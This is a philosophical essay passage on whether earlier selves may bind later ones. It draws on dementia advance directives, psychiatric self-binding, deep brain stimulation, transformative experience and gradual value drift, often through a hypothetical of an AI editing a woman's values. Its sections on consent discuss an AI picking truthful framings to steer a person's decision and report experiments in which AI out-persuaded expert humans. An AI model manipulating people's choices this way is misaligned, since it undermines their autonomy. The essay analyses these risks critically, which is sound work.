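Much of the debate about binding a later self concerns dementia. An advance directive is an instruction a patient writes for a time when she can no longer make medical decisions. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) retells an example from Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion*. A medical student got to know Margo, who had advanced dementia and was one of the happiest people he had ever met. Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier she had signed a directive refusing all treatment except palliative care if she developed dementia. If Margo now catches pneumonia, her doctors must decide whether to give her antibiotics.

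Dworkin would follow the directive. Agnieszka Jaworska, who is a party to the debate herself, sets out his reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. It rests on four premises:

1. People have experiential interests, which concern how their lives feel, and critical interests, which concern whether the things they value come about.
2. It can still make sense to satisfy a person's critical interest after she has stopped caring about it.
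3. A person's most important interests are the ones she defines for herself while she is capable of autonomy, which for Dworkin means acting from genuine preference, conviction or a sense of self.
4. Margo has permanently lost that capacity, but she is still the same person.

Dworkin supports the second premise with the example of a sailor who loved his wooden boat. After the sailor's death, it still makes sense to look after the boat for his sake. On the fourth premise, Dworkin (1986) accepts in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* that any theory of the rights of people with dementia has to settle whether they are still the same people, and he holds that they are. It follows that avoiding a life she thought degrading is still among Margo's most important interests, and that her present contentment cannot outweigh it. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*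 defends this conclusion by arguing that disregarding her directive would be crueller than withholding the antibiotics.

If a procedure makes the later self more capable, the fourth premise is false. The mathematician can act from conviction at least as well as the campaigner could, so she can define new critical interests for herself. The second premise still gives the AI a reason to care about the tenants for the campaigner's sake, as one might look after the sailor's boat, but no reason to alter the mathematician. The mathematician's greater intelligence gives her no extra authority either. If greater ability conferred authority, the AI could overrule both women. Dworkin's argument depends on a threshold of ability, and both women are above it.

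Someone could also be brilliant and still fall below the threshold. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, quotes Dworkin's idea that a person has a sense of "a whole life" that she can evaluate. A successor might outscore the original on every intelligence test but no longer be able to think about her life as a whole. Dworkin's argument would then support an instruction to change her back.

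Rebecca Dresser rejects Dworkin's conclusion for two reasons. A decision can affect only the present and the future, so she thinks doctors should do what is best for the current patient, even if the patient's past wishes go unfulfilled. And if dementia has broken most of the patient's psychological connections with her past, the woman who signed the directive may have been someone else. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, concludes that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when patients can still enjoy their lives and take part in them.

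Dresser's argument is stronger for the mathematician than for Margo, because the mathematician can say what is best for her, without a doctor having to work it out. But it is equally strong for successors whom nobody should have created. If a procedure went wrong and left Ruth placid and incurious, an AI that reasoned like Dresser would serve the placid woman and treat the campaigner's instructions as out of date. Such an AI would have to be extremely careful before the procedure, while it still served the original Ruth.

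Jeff McMahan accepts that the same individual may survive severe dementia, but he thinks earlier and later selves have less reason to care about each other as their psychological connections weaken. When an earlier person's interests conflict with those of a patient who is no longer a person, he still sides with the earlier person, because she was rational and autonomous and her interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. Both reasons would favour the later self if she were an upload who reasoned better than the original and lived for a thousand years.

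Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* disputes the premise that patients with dementia have lost the capacity for autonomy. She thinks Dworkin's definition treats two abilities as one, holding values and acting on them in a complicated world. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be constantly confused about what she is doing and still believe that family matters and that helping others is good. Jaworska argues that holding values is enough for autonomy, since carers can help the patient act on them. On this view, the patient's present attachment to her family outweighs a directive she wrote when she valued independence above everything. Seana Shiffrin requires even less for autonomy, only the ability to control one's experience by making choices.

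A more capable successor easily passes both tests. Jaworska's argument would also protect a successor damaged by a procedure. If Ruth came out of an upload confused but devoted to her friends, the AI should help her be a good friend before looking for instructions from the original. But a test of whether someone holds values does not distinguish Jaworska's patient, who retains some of the values she always had, from the mathematician, whose values the AI installed.

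Jaworska grants that the earlier person has a serious interest in the integrity of her life story, but argues that a few years of senility at the end can do only limited damage to it, and that staying alive matters more to the patient. This reasoning depends on the last stage being short. If Ruth spent forty years as herself and then a thousand on mathematics, the campaign would be a small early part of a mathematician's life. Both the campaigner and the mathematician would then have much more at stake than Margo's earlier and later selves did.

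Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock consider what would follow if the patient were no longer the same individual. They think that if she is still a person, nobody else may take over her affairs, but if she is no longer a person, the earlier person has "something like a property right" to decide what happens to her, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses. Jaworska points out that extending such a right to a conscious being is controversial.

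The mathematician is plainly a person, so this right would give the campaigner no power over her. But if an upload had no experiences and was not a person, the original person's instructions could govern it as a will governs an estate. The AI would have to decide whether the upload was a person before it knew whose instructions to follow, and it couldn't settle this by asking, because an accurate upload would insist that it was a person either way.

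### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Severe episodes of bipolar disorder end, unlike dementia, and the patient can then look back on what she wanted during them. Since the 1970s, some psychiatrists, lawyers and patients have promoted self-binding directives, also called Ulysses contracts, in which a patient who is well tells clinicians to treat her during a future episode even if she refuses. Mental health laws in parts of Europe, North America and Australasia now provide for them.

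*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in 2017, which 932 people who said they had a professional diagnosis completed. One question was about a person stating that she wants others to respect her advance care plan even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode. Of the 932, 719 (77 per cent) thought this was definitely or probably a good idea, 120 were neutral and 90 were against it. The researchers then analysed the reasons given by 565 respondents, many of whom gave more than one.

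| Reason | In favour (463 people) | Neutral (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts thinking | 411 | 8 | 8 |
| Thinking can be valid during illness | 7 | 5 | 26 |
| Practical benefits, such as lower risk | 58 | 2 | 1 |
| More autonomy or empowerment | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Practical harms | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Harm to autonomy or rights | 1 | 7 | 26 |
| Problems with writing or using the directive | 63 | 36 | 33 |

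Most supporters described a distinct change in their thinking when they became ill, and some said they turned into a different person. One supporter, who already lets staff detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." An opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." Another did not want any treatment for mania, because their manic periods were happy and productive and moved their life on in important ways. Practical worries included outdated plans, pressure from relatives, and how clinicians could be sure that someone had lost the ability to decide.

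The sample is a weak guide to what patients in general think. The response rate was 5.6 per cent, most respondents were white British women, and the question opened with the statement that some people think the idea is a good one. But many supporters knew what they were agreeing to. About 36 per cent had been formally detained, compared with 25 per cent of opponents. Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues (2019), in *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier analysis of the same survey, found that interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services.

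The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to abolish involuntary treatment and rejects the concept of impaired decision-making capacity, though it supports people's right to plan ahead. Gergel and her co-authors reply that many patients see self-binding as a way to exercise their autonomy. This is a good argument against a complete ban, but it doesn't justify holding survey respondents who opposed self-binding to a plan they never wanted.

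The survey also gives little support to Ruth's five-year instruction. Most respondents assumed that clinicians would apply a directive only when illness had impaired the patient's ability to decide. Ruth's instruction would apply whether or not she could decide. Some scholars have proposed directives of this kind, which Gergel's team describe as the most controversial. The respondents had also experienced both being well and being ill, whereas Ruth has never been a mathematician.

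Patients' later approval is also less helpful than it seems. In a small body of research, a substantial proportion of patients said afterwards that their involuntary treatment was justified. But Ruth, like Irene in Case A, would probably be glad of whichever outcome she got, so her approval would be weak evidence that it was the right one. Approval after a psychotic episode is more persuasive because there are independent reasons to think that psychosis damages judgement.

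### A choice made with the stimulation off

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by passing a current through electrodes in the brain. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man whose stimulator made him manic three years after surgeons implanted the electrodes. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and lost the competence to make decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. Adjusting the stimulation restored his insight and judgement, but his Parkinson's symptoms then became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting relieved both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms, so he could live either in a nursing home, bedridden but in good mental condition, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks.

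After a thorough ethical evaluation, the clinicians asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent in that state. He chose to have the stimulation, and they arranged his legal commitment to a chronic psychiatric ward, as he wished.

The clinicians required him to be competent when he chose, but they let him choose a treatment that would leave him incompetent. An AI that put mental competence above every other part of agency would have kept him in bed, which would be hard to defend because he understood both lives and preferred the one with stimulation. The clinicians could also restore his competence by turning the stimulation down, but nobody could return a person to their earlier state after their brain had been sliced for scanning.

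A single case cannot show how often patients would make this choice, or that he chose well. It also does not show which self to obey when both are competent, because the doctors considered him competent in only one of his two states. One philosopher suggested that he might have felt more authentic with the stimulation on, but *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* points out that this is speculation, not based on the patient's own testimony.

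The case's lead author returned to it in Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*. They distinguish numerical identity, being the same individual, from narrative identity, which covers a person's self-understanding, values, social roles and habits. They think stimulation changes only narrative identity, as divorce or the death of a spouse can, and that what matters is whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. This is a sensible question, but the patient's answer may depend on the stimulator's setting at the time.

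*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D’Sa, 2025) considers a patient who is competent whether her stimulator is on or off, but wants different things in each state. The fictional example is a woman with bowel cancer whose stimulator lowers her mood. When the device is on, she wants a simpler operation that would improve her quality of life but leave the cancer in place. When it is off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove the cancer.

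Meier and D'Sa suggest five ways to proceed. Doctors could follow the choice the patient makes in her usual state, but her usual state may change after the operation. They could follow her latest choice, but she might have made it in a setting she has hardly lived with. Following her earliest choice would give her the least time to think, and it would require a new legal mechanism, because under present law a competent patient's earlier decision does not bind her. Doctors could also show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask again, but she can never assess both sets of reasons from a neutral position, since the device is always either on or off. Finally, they could redesign the treatments until she makes the same choice in both states, though this might leave her with little to choose between. Meier and D'Sa do not recommend one option for all cases.

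An AI could probably manage the last two better than a busy hospital. It could record the campaigner's reasons for wanting a five-year limit and play the recording to the mathematician. If the campaigner mainly feared that the tenants would lose, the mathematician might agree to pay for a good solicitor, which would satisfy them both. But if the campaigner feared becoming someone who did not care about the tenants, hiring a solicitor would not address that fear.

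### When an AI could enforce an earlier instruction

The case for enforcement is strongest when the successor cannot make the decision in question. Dworkin and most supporters of self-binding directives agree on this. The AI would have to judge her ability without counting disagreement with the original against her. One model is the test in the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, which is whether a person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. A serious difficulty is that this test was designed for ordinary human minds. An enhanced successor might give reasons that no human assessor could follow, and the AI alone would decide whether she was confused or had understood something new. An AI that had promised to restore the original would also have a motive to find her confused.

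The original should also know what she is binding her successor to. People with bipolar disorder can draw on earlier episodes, and Ruth could try loving mathematics for a week before she wrote her instruction. But a week wouldn't show her what five years would be like, and once the AI had changed her back, she would remember it with a campaigner's feelings. If the successor were far more intelligent, Ruth might not be able to understand her memories of the trial at all. This condition is easiest to meet when the change is small, which is also when the original least needs protection.

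Even a competent successor may have to accept limits on how she uses the original's property. Suppose the campaigner puts half her savings into a fund for the tenants before the procedure. The AI can refuse to give that money to the mathematician, however good her reasons, because the refusal does not interfere with her mind. Beck's objection to the Russian also applies here. If the successor is a different person from the campaigner, someone who had the money for a few decades could control it against the wishes of someone who might need it for centuries. The objection is weaker for money the campaigner already owns than for an inheritance she has yet to receive, and the AI could insist that she leave her successor enough to live on.

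Finally, the effects should be temporary, and the successor should be able to challenge them. The AI might agree to wait a month before erasing the mathematician's memories of the campaign, in case she changed her mind. A delay gives the original little protection, because a successor with settled values can wait it out, but anything more permanent would make the right to challenge it worthless. If the AI restored Ruth's old ambitions, the mathematician could no longer object, and the campaigner would not want to object on her behalf.

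The five-year instruction therefore fails if the mathematician is competent, whether or not a general ban on giving up one's freedom would also exclude it. The drawback is that Ruth might never dare to try mathematics without a guaranteed way back. She could also argue that the mathematician exists only because of the agreement, but children exist only because of their parents' decisions, yet parents are not entitled to have a grown child's mind altered. Before the procedure, the AI should tell Ruth that it will remind the mathematician of the instruction and offer to change her back, but will not force her. If Ruth finds that unacceptable, she has a good reason not to go ahead.

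## What makes a change of values the person's own choice

A surgeon may operate on a patient who understands the operation and agrees to it without pressure. Ruth's request for a love of mathematics seems to meet this standard, because the AI told her the truth about the procedure and nobody pushed her. But the standard is harder to apply when the operation changes what the patient values. Ruth may not be able to understand beforehand what she is agreeing to, and a much cleverer adviser might get her to agree without lying or making threats.

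### Choices that nobody can evaluate beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. The vampires you know are delighted with their new lives, but one of them, an old friend who hesitated before joining, explains that you have to become a vampire to understand why. Paul calls a change like this a transformative experience. A person can find out what it is like only by having it, and it changes something central in what they care about. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child, and she thinks that emigrating or joining the army can have the same effects.

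Paul's argument applies to people who want to decide by what their future lives would be like for them. They would normally imagine each life, judge how good it would be, and allow for how likely it was. With a transformative experience, they can't judge how good the outcome would be, and better statistics would tell them only how likely it was. Their preferences will change too, so even if they could imagine the new life perfectly, they would still have to decide whether to judge it by their present preferences or their future ones. Paul concludes that the ordinary account of responsible choice fails for some of the most important decisions people make, and that life is more of a gamble than we usually recognise.

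Whether this affects Ruth depends on why she asks. If she wants the theorem proved and thinks a love of mathematics would keep her working on it, she doesn't need to know what that love feels like. If she asks because she imagines being happily absorbed in the work, she is relying on a guess, even if the AI has been truthful.

### Partial knowledge, testimony and discovery

Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects their replies. Harman argues that helping to raise a much younger sibling teaches something about parenthood, and Sharadin adds that many people already know what it is like to lack sleep and money. Arpaly attributes much of our ignorance to details that never occur to us. For instance, few people have noticed that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold before it reached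 the stomach.

A superintelligence would be very good at pointing out such details. Paul replies to Harman that an experience will not be transformative for someone who already knows enough about it. This preserves the definition, but it also means that Ruth, who knows what it is to want something badly, may be able to judge her third request fairly well. She would be much less able to judge the offer of a new sense, because she has never experienced anything like it.

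Other people's testimony might help someone decide whether to have an experience she can't imagine beforehand. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa describe a mystery box that gives a good experience to everyone who looks inside, although nobody can say what the experience is like. It seems reasonable to look. Paul replies that a person who looks is relying on other people's ratings, whereas an authentic choice of this importance requires her to assign the value herself. That demand looks excessive for a box that gives pleasure and leaves its users otherwise unchanged, but it is more reasonable for a procedure that also changes how its users rate things.

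Moss raises a different difficulty about testimony, which is that a figure for a whole group may not apply to everyone in it. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, a woman who may decline one cannot rely on the figure of one half. Similarly, if nine in ten people who asked for a love of mathematics were happy with it, but most of them had been lonely students, the figure might not apply to a campaigner with many friends. An AI with enough records could find out which differences matter, though only after many people had taken the risk.

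Paul's solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. Although Ruth cannot know whether she would enjoy the mathematician's life, she can know whether she wants to find out who she would become. One objection is that this seems a poor reason to have a child or marry someone, because it leaves out the other person. Another is that it doesn't help anyone choose between two transformations. This is a serious weakness if an AI can offer thousands of edits, because every edit would reveal something, and curiosity gives Ruth no reason to prefer one that led her to mathematics over one that made her cruel.

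None of this entitles the AI to refuse Ruth. Akhlaghi argues that interference is especially hard to defend when people choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become, because they are shaping themselves by choosing it. And if valid consent required knowing what the new life would be like, hardly anyone could consent to becoming a parent. So something other than foresight must make Ruth's consent valid.

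### Working towards a value

Agnes Callard thinks people acquire values gradually and treats the moment of decision as one part of that longer process, according to *Aspiration*, Thomason's review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine. She rejects the assumption that a person simply decides to be changed and the change then unfolds by itself. Prospective parents, for example, have usually imagined parenthood, tried to learn about it and watched other people's children before they decide.

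Agnes Callard uses the term "aspiration" for the rational work of coming to care about something new. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, retells her example of two students in a music class. One wants a good grade and would happily get it without learning to appreciate music. The other also wants the grade, but she would turn down any method that didn't bring her closer to loving music. She doesn't love it yet, can't explain what she expects to get from it, and has to promise herself chocolate to sit through a symphony. Callard says this student acts on a "proleptic" reason, which combines something that appeals to her now with a value she will fully grasp only later.

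The account is meant to solve a puzzle that Callard (2018) adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson in *The Problem of Self-Creation*. If Ruth's new values follow from values she already had, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If they don't follow, they came by chance or from outside, and the change is something that happened to her. Either way, she doesn't seem to have given herself new values. Callard answers by reversing the usual direction of authority, in which the earlier self directs the later one, as when Parfit's young Russian gave orders to his later self. An aspirant has an inkling of a value, looks up to the future self who will grasp it fully, and measures her own attempts by that self's standards.

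Katsafanas doubts that acquiring a new value requires a special kind of reason. He once hated running but wanted to enjoy it, partly because it got him outdoors and cleared his mind, and he kept at it until he loved running for its own sake. He argues that ordinary reasons explain each stage, since running became easier and he noticed more in it to like. This is a good objection to Callard's theory of reasons, but it matters less for Ruth, because Katsafanas agrees that people deliberately acquire new values, and his own example also involves gradual work.

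An instant edit would not count as aspiration on Callard's account. Parents and teachers can help an aspirant, but they typically cannot do the work for her. Callard contrasts this with medicine, where the patient already knows she wants to be cured and can leave the rest to the doctor. An aspirant can't be sure she wants the value until she has it, and finding out is part of her task. When the AI installs a love of mathematics in Ruth, it treats her like a patient who already knows what she wants.

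Even if Ruth ends up with the same love of mathematics either way, years of study let her test whether the subject deserves it. She has contact with mathematics throughout and can give it up if it disappoints her. Studying matters for this reason, since effort has no obvious merit of its own. The edit makes her love mathematics whether or not she would have found anything in it to love.

An edit could still help an aspirant. If Ruth has some feeling for proofs but is too exhausted to continue after half an hour, a procedure that gave her more stamina would help her the way chocolate helps the music student. She would still have to find out whether she likes mathematics. Removing a fear of failure that had kept her from showing anyone her work would help in a similar way.

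Aspiration is an imperfect model even without edits. Katsafanas points out that Callard's aspirants all have people to emulate, and the first mind of a new kind would have nobody. A cult recruit can also work hard to acquire the cult's values, so effort alone doesn't make a change of values free or good.

### Three tests of approval

If an AI cannot tell from Ruth's effort whether a change of values is her own choice, it might consider her approval instead. It could ask whether she approves of the new values before the change, approves of them afterwards, or approves of the process that leads to them.

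Requiring people to approve of a change in their values beforehand is too strict, because it would exclude most moral growth. Suppose Ruth's landlord blames his tenants for the damp in their flats and despises people who pity them. A burst pipe forces him out of his house, and he spends the winter in one of his own flats. By spring he is ashamed of how he has treated people. In the autumn he would have rejected his new values, because he could judge them only by his old ones. Callard argues more generally that people can endorse only what they already value, so endorsement alone can't be how they acquire new values. People can also learn from moral failure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, though nobody would approve of the failure in advance.

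An AI that insisted on approval beforehand could even prevent growth. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot that serves only Charlie's initial values would probably encourage his unhealthy thought patterns, although he might have come to question them on his own. An AI must still ask the landlord before editing his brain, and he can refuse. But if he agrees to spend a winter in the flat, he doesn't also have to approve beforehand of the man he will become.

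Approval afterwards is too weak a test, because the change itself can produce the approval. Suppose somebody slipped a pill into Ruth's tea whose only effect was to make her glad to have taken it. She would be grateful, and by this test nobody would have wronged her. Adding the same effect to other procedures could make people glad to have lost their memories, friends or interests.

If 90 per cent of people are glad of a change that was good for them, and 30 per cent are glad of a change that was bad for them, then learning that someone is glad triples the odds that her change was good. The pill makes everyone glad of the change, whether it was good or bad for them, so learning that someone is glad doesn't change the odds.

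Any edit to a person's values works partly like the pill, because she then uses the edited values to judge the edit. The final-reward rule has the same weakness. Regret is much more informative than gladness. If 95 per cent of people are glad of a good edit and 80 per cent are glad of a bad one, gladness raises the odds that the edit was good by less than a fifth, but regret cuts them to a quarter of what they were. An AI should therefore give far more weight to edited people's complaints than to their thanks.

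Asking for a person's approval both before and after the change would not be enough, since someone could talk Ruth into taking the pill. Asking whether the person approves of the process handles both examples better. The landlord could accept in the autumn that living in the flat is a fair way to learn about it, even if he didn't want to end up ashamed. The pill fails this test because it makes Ruth glad whatever the facts are, whereas the landlord would have kept his opinion if the flat had been dry.

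The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann developed a standard of this third kind. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* outlines the argument that human values can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence these changes, so an AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. In her example, Daniel and Elsa both come to love jazz, but only Elsa's change is objectionable. Since the taste is the same, the fault must lie in how she acquired it. Ammann proposes to judge a change by how far the person determined the process themselves.

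By this standard, Ruth's edit is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. She asked for it and chose the values she would end up with, which most people never do. But she cannot correct the change once the procedure has begun. Years of study with the AI as her tutor would meet the standard better. A sequence of small edits with pauses between them would restore some control, though a long series of approved steps has its own dangers.

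One objection is that Ruth might welcome a change, both now and after long reflection, even though it came with no means of correction. The change would then fail the standard even though nobody minds it. That may be acceptable, because the AI can't be certain in advance that she would welcome it. Another objection is that self-determination comes in degrees and can conflict with itself, as when someone deliberately restricts her later self. Ammann presents the account as preliminary. The account also relies on a person's own sense of what process is fair, which an AI could influence as easily as anything else.

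### Consent when the adviser is a superintelligence

Suppose the AI can predict how Ruth will react to every possible description of the procedure. It could pick a truthful one that leads her to accept, or an equally truthful one that leads her to refuse. Her answer would then depend on which answer the AI preferred, and very little on her.

Present systems are much weaker than this but already persuade better than experts in some conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), a preprint that first appeared in June 2026, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether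 the persuader was human. Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The table gives the average shift in opinion, in points, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
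| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (second experiment only) |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were almost entirely unable to tell which persuaders made false claims. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

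These results don't show that AI can permanently change anyone's values. A person can change her mind about a policy because she has heard new facts, while caring about the same things as before, and nobody in the experiments faced a decision that would alter what they cared about. The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations.

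The fading of these effects is only partly reassuring in Ruth's case, because her agreement to an irreversible procedure has to last only until the procedure begins. The researchers also leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects. Their participants did not know the persuaders beforehand, whereas Ruth has relied on her AI for years.

### Making the advice less one-sided

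Neutral presentation could reduce the AI's influence on the choice, but might not remove it. The AI could describe the case for and against the edit at equal length, slowly and in plain words. The experiments give some support to limits on speed and length, but the restricted AI still moved opinions by nearly 10 points, about as much as some of the best debaters in the world. It was trying to persuade, unlike a neutral adviser, but earlier research that Hackenburg's team cite suggests that ordinary conversations with chatbots can also shift political views. Labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive.

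Neutrality is also hard to define, because any description the AI gives must leave out nearly everything it knows. The AI might test its advice by predicting what Ruth would decide after the most favourable truthful description and after the least favourable one. If she would accept the edit either way, her choice depends little on the wording. The test may be too strict, since a superintelligence could perhaps find a truthful description that would put anyone off anything.

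Several advisers could argue for different answers, as lawyers do in court. Each participant in the experiments talked to one persuader at a time, so the results don't show whether two opposing AIs would cancel each other's influence. If the number of claims matters more than their accuracy, the advisers would need equal time and somebody to check their facts. They would also have to be independent, because if one superintelligence supplied all of Ruth's advisers, it could decide how well each argued. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind the most persuasive systems could influence public debates by deciding which positions their models argue for.

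People who have already had the edit know things that no other adviser does, but the approval pill is a reason to be careful with their advice. Paul raises the same worry about the vampires, who have a reputation for manipulation and may have had their desires twisted by the bite. Transformation can also make people worse. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of war, which leaves some people kinder and others more callous, and those who become callous might not see the change as a loss.

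People who have had the edit can report what happened more reliably than they can judge whether the edit was worth having. Ruth could ask them how many hours they work, which friends they still see, and what they have stopped doing. She could also talk to people who knew them before and after, people who had the edit reversed, and people who considered it and decided against it.

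## How many small chosen changes can add up to lost values

Ruth could understand and agree to each of a hundred edits to her mind, be glad of each one afterwards, and still no longer care about anything she cared about at the start. Value drift is change in values that accumulates over time, whether or not the person chose each step. An AI that considered each request separately could help with all hundred edits without finding a reason to object.

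### Gandhi's pills

In *Fences on a slippery (snowy) slope*, Alexander (2012) explains the problem with a story in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He would refuse it even for $1 million, because he is still a pacifist when he decides and he knows that people would die. They then offer him $1 million to take a pill that would make him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody and the money could save lives.

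Gandhi might decide, after careful thought, to take five of these pills and stop, gaining $5 million and keeping 95 per cent of his pacifism. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95 per cent of the original's reluctance to kill. He finds the original a little self-righteous and wouldn't mind dropping to 90. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor who is five points more willing to kill, he keeps taking pills until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi. Alexander takes one point off the original hundred for each pill, so on his count the reluctance would run out after 100 pills and $100 million.

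Refusing even the first pill seems a waste of a million dollars, because the 99 per cent Gandhi would behave almost exactly like the original. Alexander instead recommends a Schelling fence, a limit that Gandhi commits to in advance. Gandhi sets this limit at a Schelling point (named after the economist Thomas Schelling), an option that people settle on because it stands out, such as a round number. He could swear to stop after five pills, or he could give his most treasured possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if Gandhi ever took a sixth.

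The friend's threat works only if the later Gandhi still values the possessions. He probably would, since the pills affect only his attitude to killing. Ruth's edits change more of what she values, and if she left her campaign records with a friend as a pledge, the mathematician might let them burn. An AI that declined to supply the sixth pill would avoid this weakness. It would also leave the successor's mind as it was, unlike Ruth's five-year instruction, which required the AI to alter a competent person against her will. Still, the later Gandhi has little reason to respect the fence. As Alexander admits, the 95 per cent Gandhi is eager to make the same kind of commitment at 90, and there is little reason to prefer 95 except that an earlier Gandhi chose it.

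In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the original version of the essay, Alexander finds the same pattern in an evening with a computer game. He means to stop at midnight. But at midnight he cares a lot about the next ten minutes and little about the difference between 12:10 and bedtime, so he plays for ten more minutes. The same thing happens at 12:10, and he is still playing at sunrise. His solution is to treat the choice at midnight as one between stopping then and probably playing all night. His preferences change as time passes, without any drug, and that is enough to make him abandon the plan he made earlier.

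### Why approval does not carry over

Gandhi's pills illustrate a general argument:

1. Each self, judging by its own values, approves of becoming the next one.
2. Approval does not carry over. The first self can approve of the second, and the second of the third, while the first disapproves of the third.
3. So the original may reject the successor at the end of the series, even though nobody along the way objected to anything.

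Chalmers's argument for gradual uploading relied on identity, which carries over from step to step. Approval may not, just as each house on a long street is near the next one but the first and last may be a mile apart. Each version of a person may approve of the next, yet the original may reject the last. She may also approve of it, since a long series of steps can take a person exactly where she wanted to go.

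The steps need not look like temptations. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) imagines a man who wants to be more altruistic. He extends his concern to all sentient creatures, then to all living things because the boundaries of sentience are unclear, and eventually to everything. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky pictured himself showing these steps to a young AI as an example of what not to do. The AI accepts the example and asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it. In another reader's continuation, Yudkowsky admits that he isn't clever enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI agrees, provided that he first states a general rule for which upgrades are safe.

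One reader thought the first step was the forbidden one, because it would be a remarkable coincidence to get several steps right without knowing what one was doing. Another chose the last step, because it is plainly wrong and there are at least reasons for the earlier ones. Parfit's combined spectrum raises a similar problem, since nobody could find the operation that turned Ruth into the admiral. There may be no single step that is the mistake, in which case an AI would need some way to measure the total change.

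### A simple model of the total

Suppose each step keeps 99 per cent of whatever overlap remains between a person's present values and her original ones. After n steps,

overlap with the original = 0.99ⁿ

| Steps | Overlap with the original |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 22 | 80.2% |
| 23 | 79.4% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

An AI could compare each new set of values with the set just before it. The overlap would be 99 per cent every time, so the AI would approve step 500 as readily as step 1. If it instead compared each new set with the original and required at least 80 per cent overlap, it would allow 22 steps and refuse the 23rd.

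The model leaves out the direction of the changes. Suppose we picture a person's values as an arrow and measure the overlap between two arrows by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. An overlap of 0.99 is a turn of about 8 degrees. If each turn goes in a new random direction, the average overlap after 100 turns is again 37 per cent. But if every turn goes the same way, the successor's values are almost at right angles to the original's after 11 turns and nearly opposed to them after 22. If the turns alternate between left and right, the person's values never move more than about 8 degrees from where they began. An AI that compared each version of the person only with the one before could not tell these histories apart, while one with the 80 per cent floor would refuse the fifth turn in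 a constant direction.

Overlap also treats all values as equally important. A woman who kept 99 of her 100 values and lost only her concern for other people's pain would pass both tests, and most people would be horrified. The model doesn't distinguish a lost value from a corrected mistake. If Ruth stopped supporting a housing policy because she learned that it raised her neighbours' rents, her overlap with her former opinions would fall, even though she still wanted the same things. The formula also ignores friends, habits and a settled job, which probably pull people back towards their old selves. It is useful for showing how quickly small losses can compound, but nobody has measured the 99 per cent figure, and a real AI would have to decide what to count before it could calculate overlap.

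### Whether people expect to change

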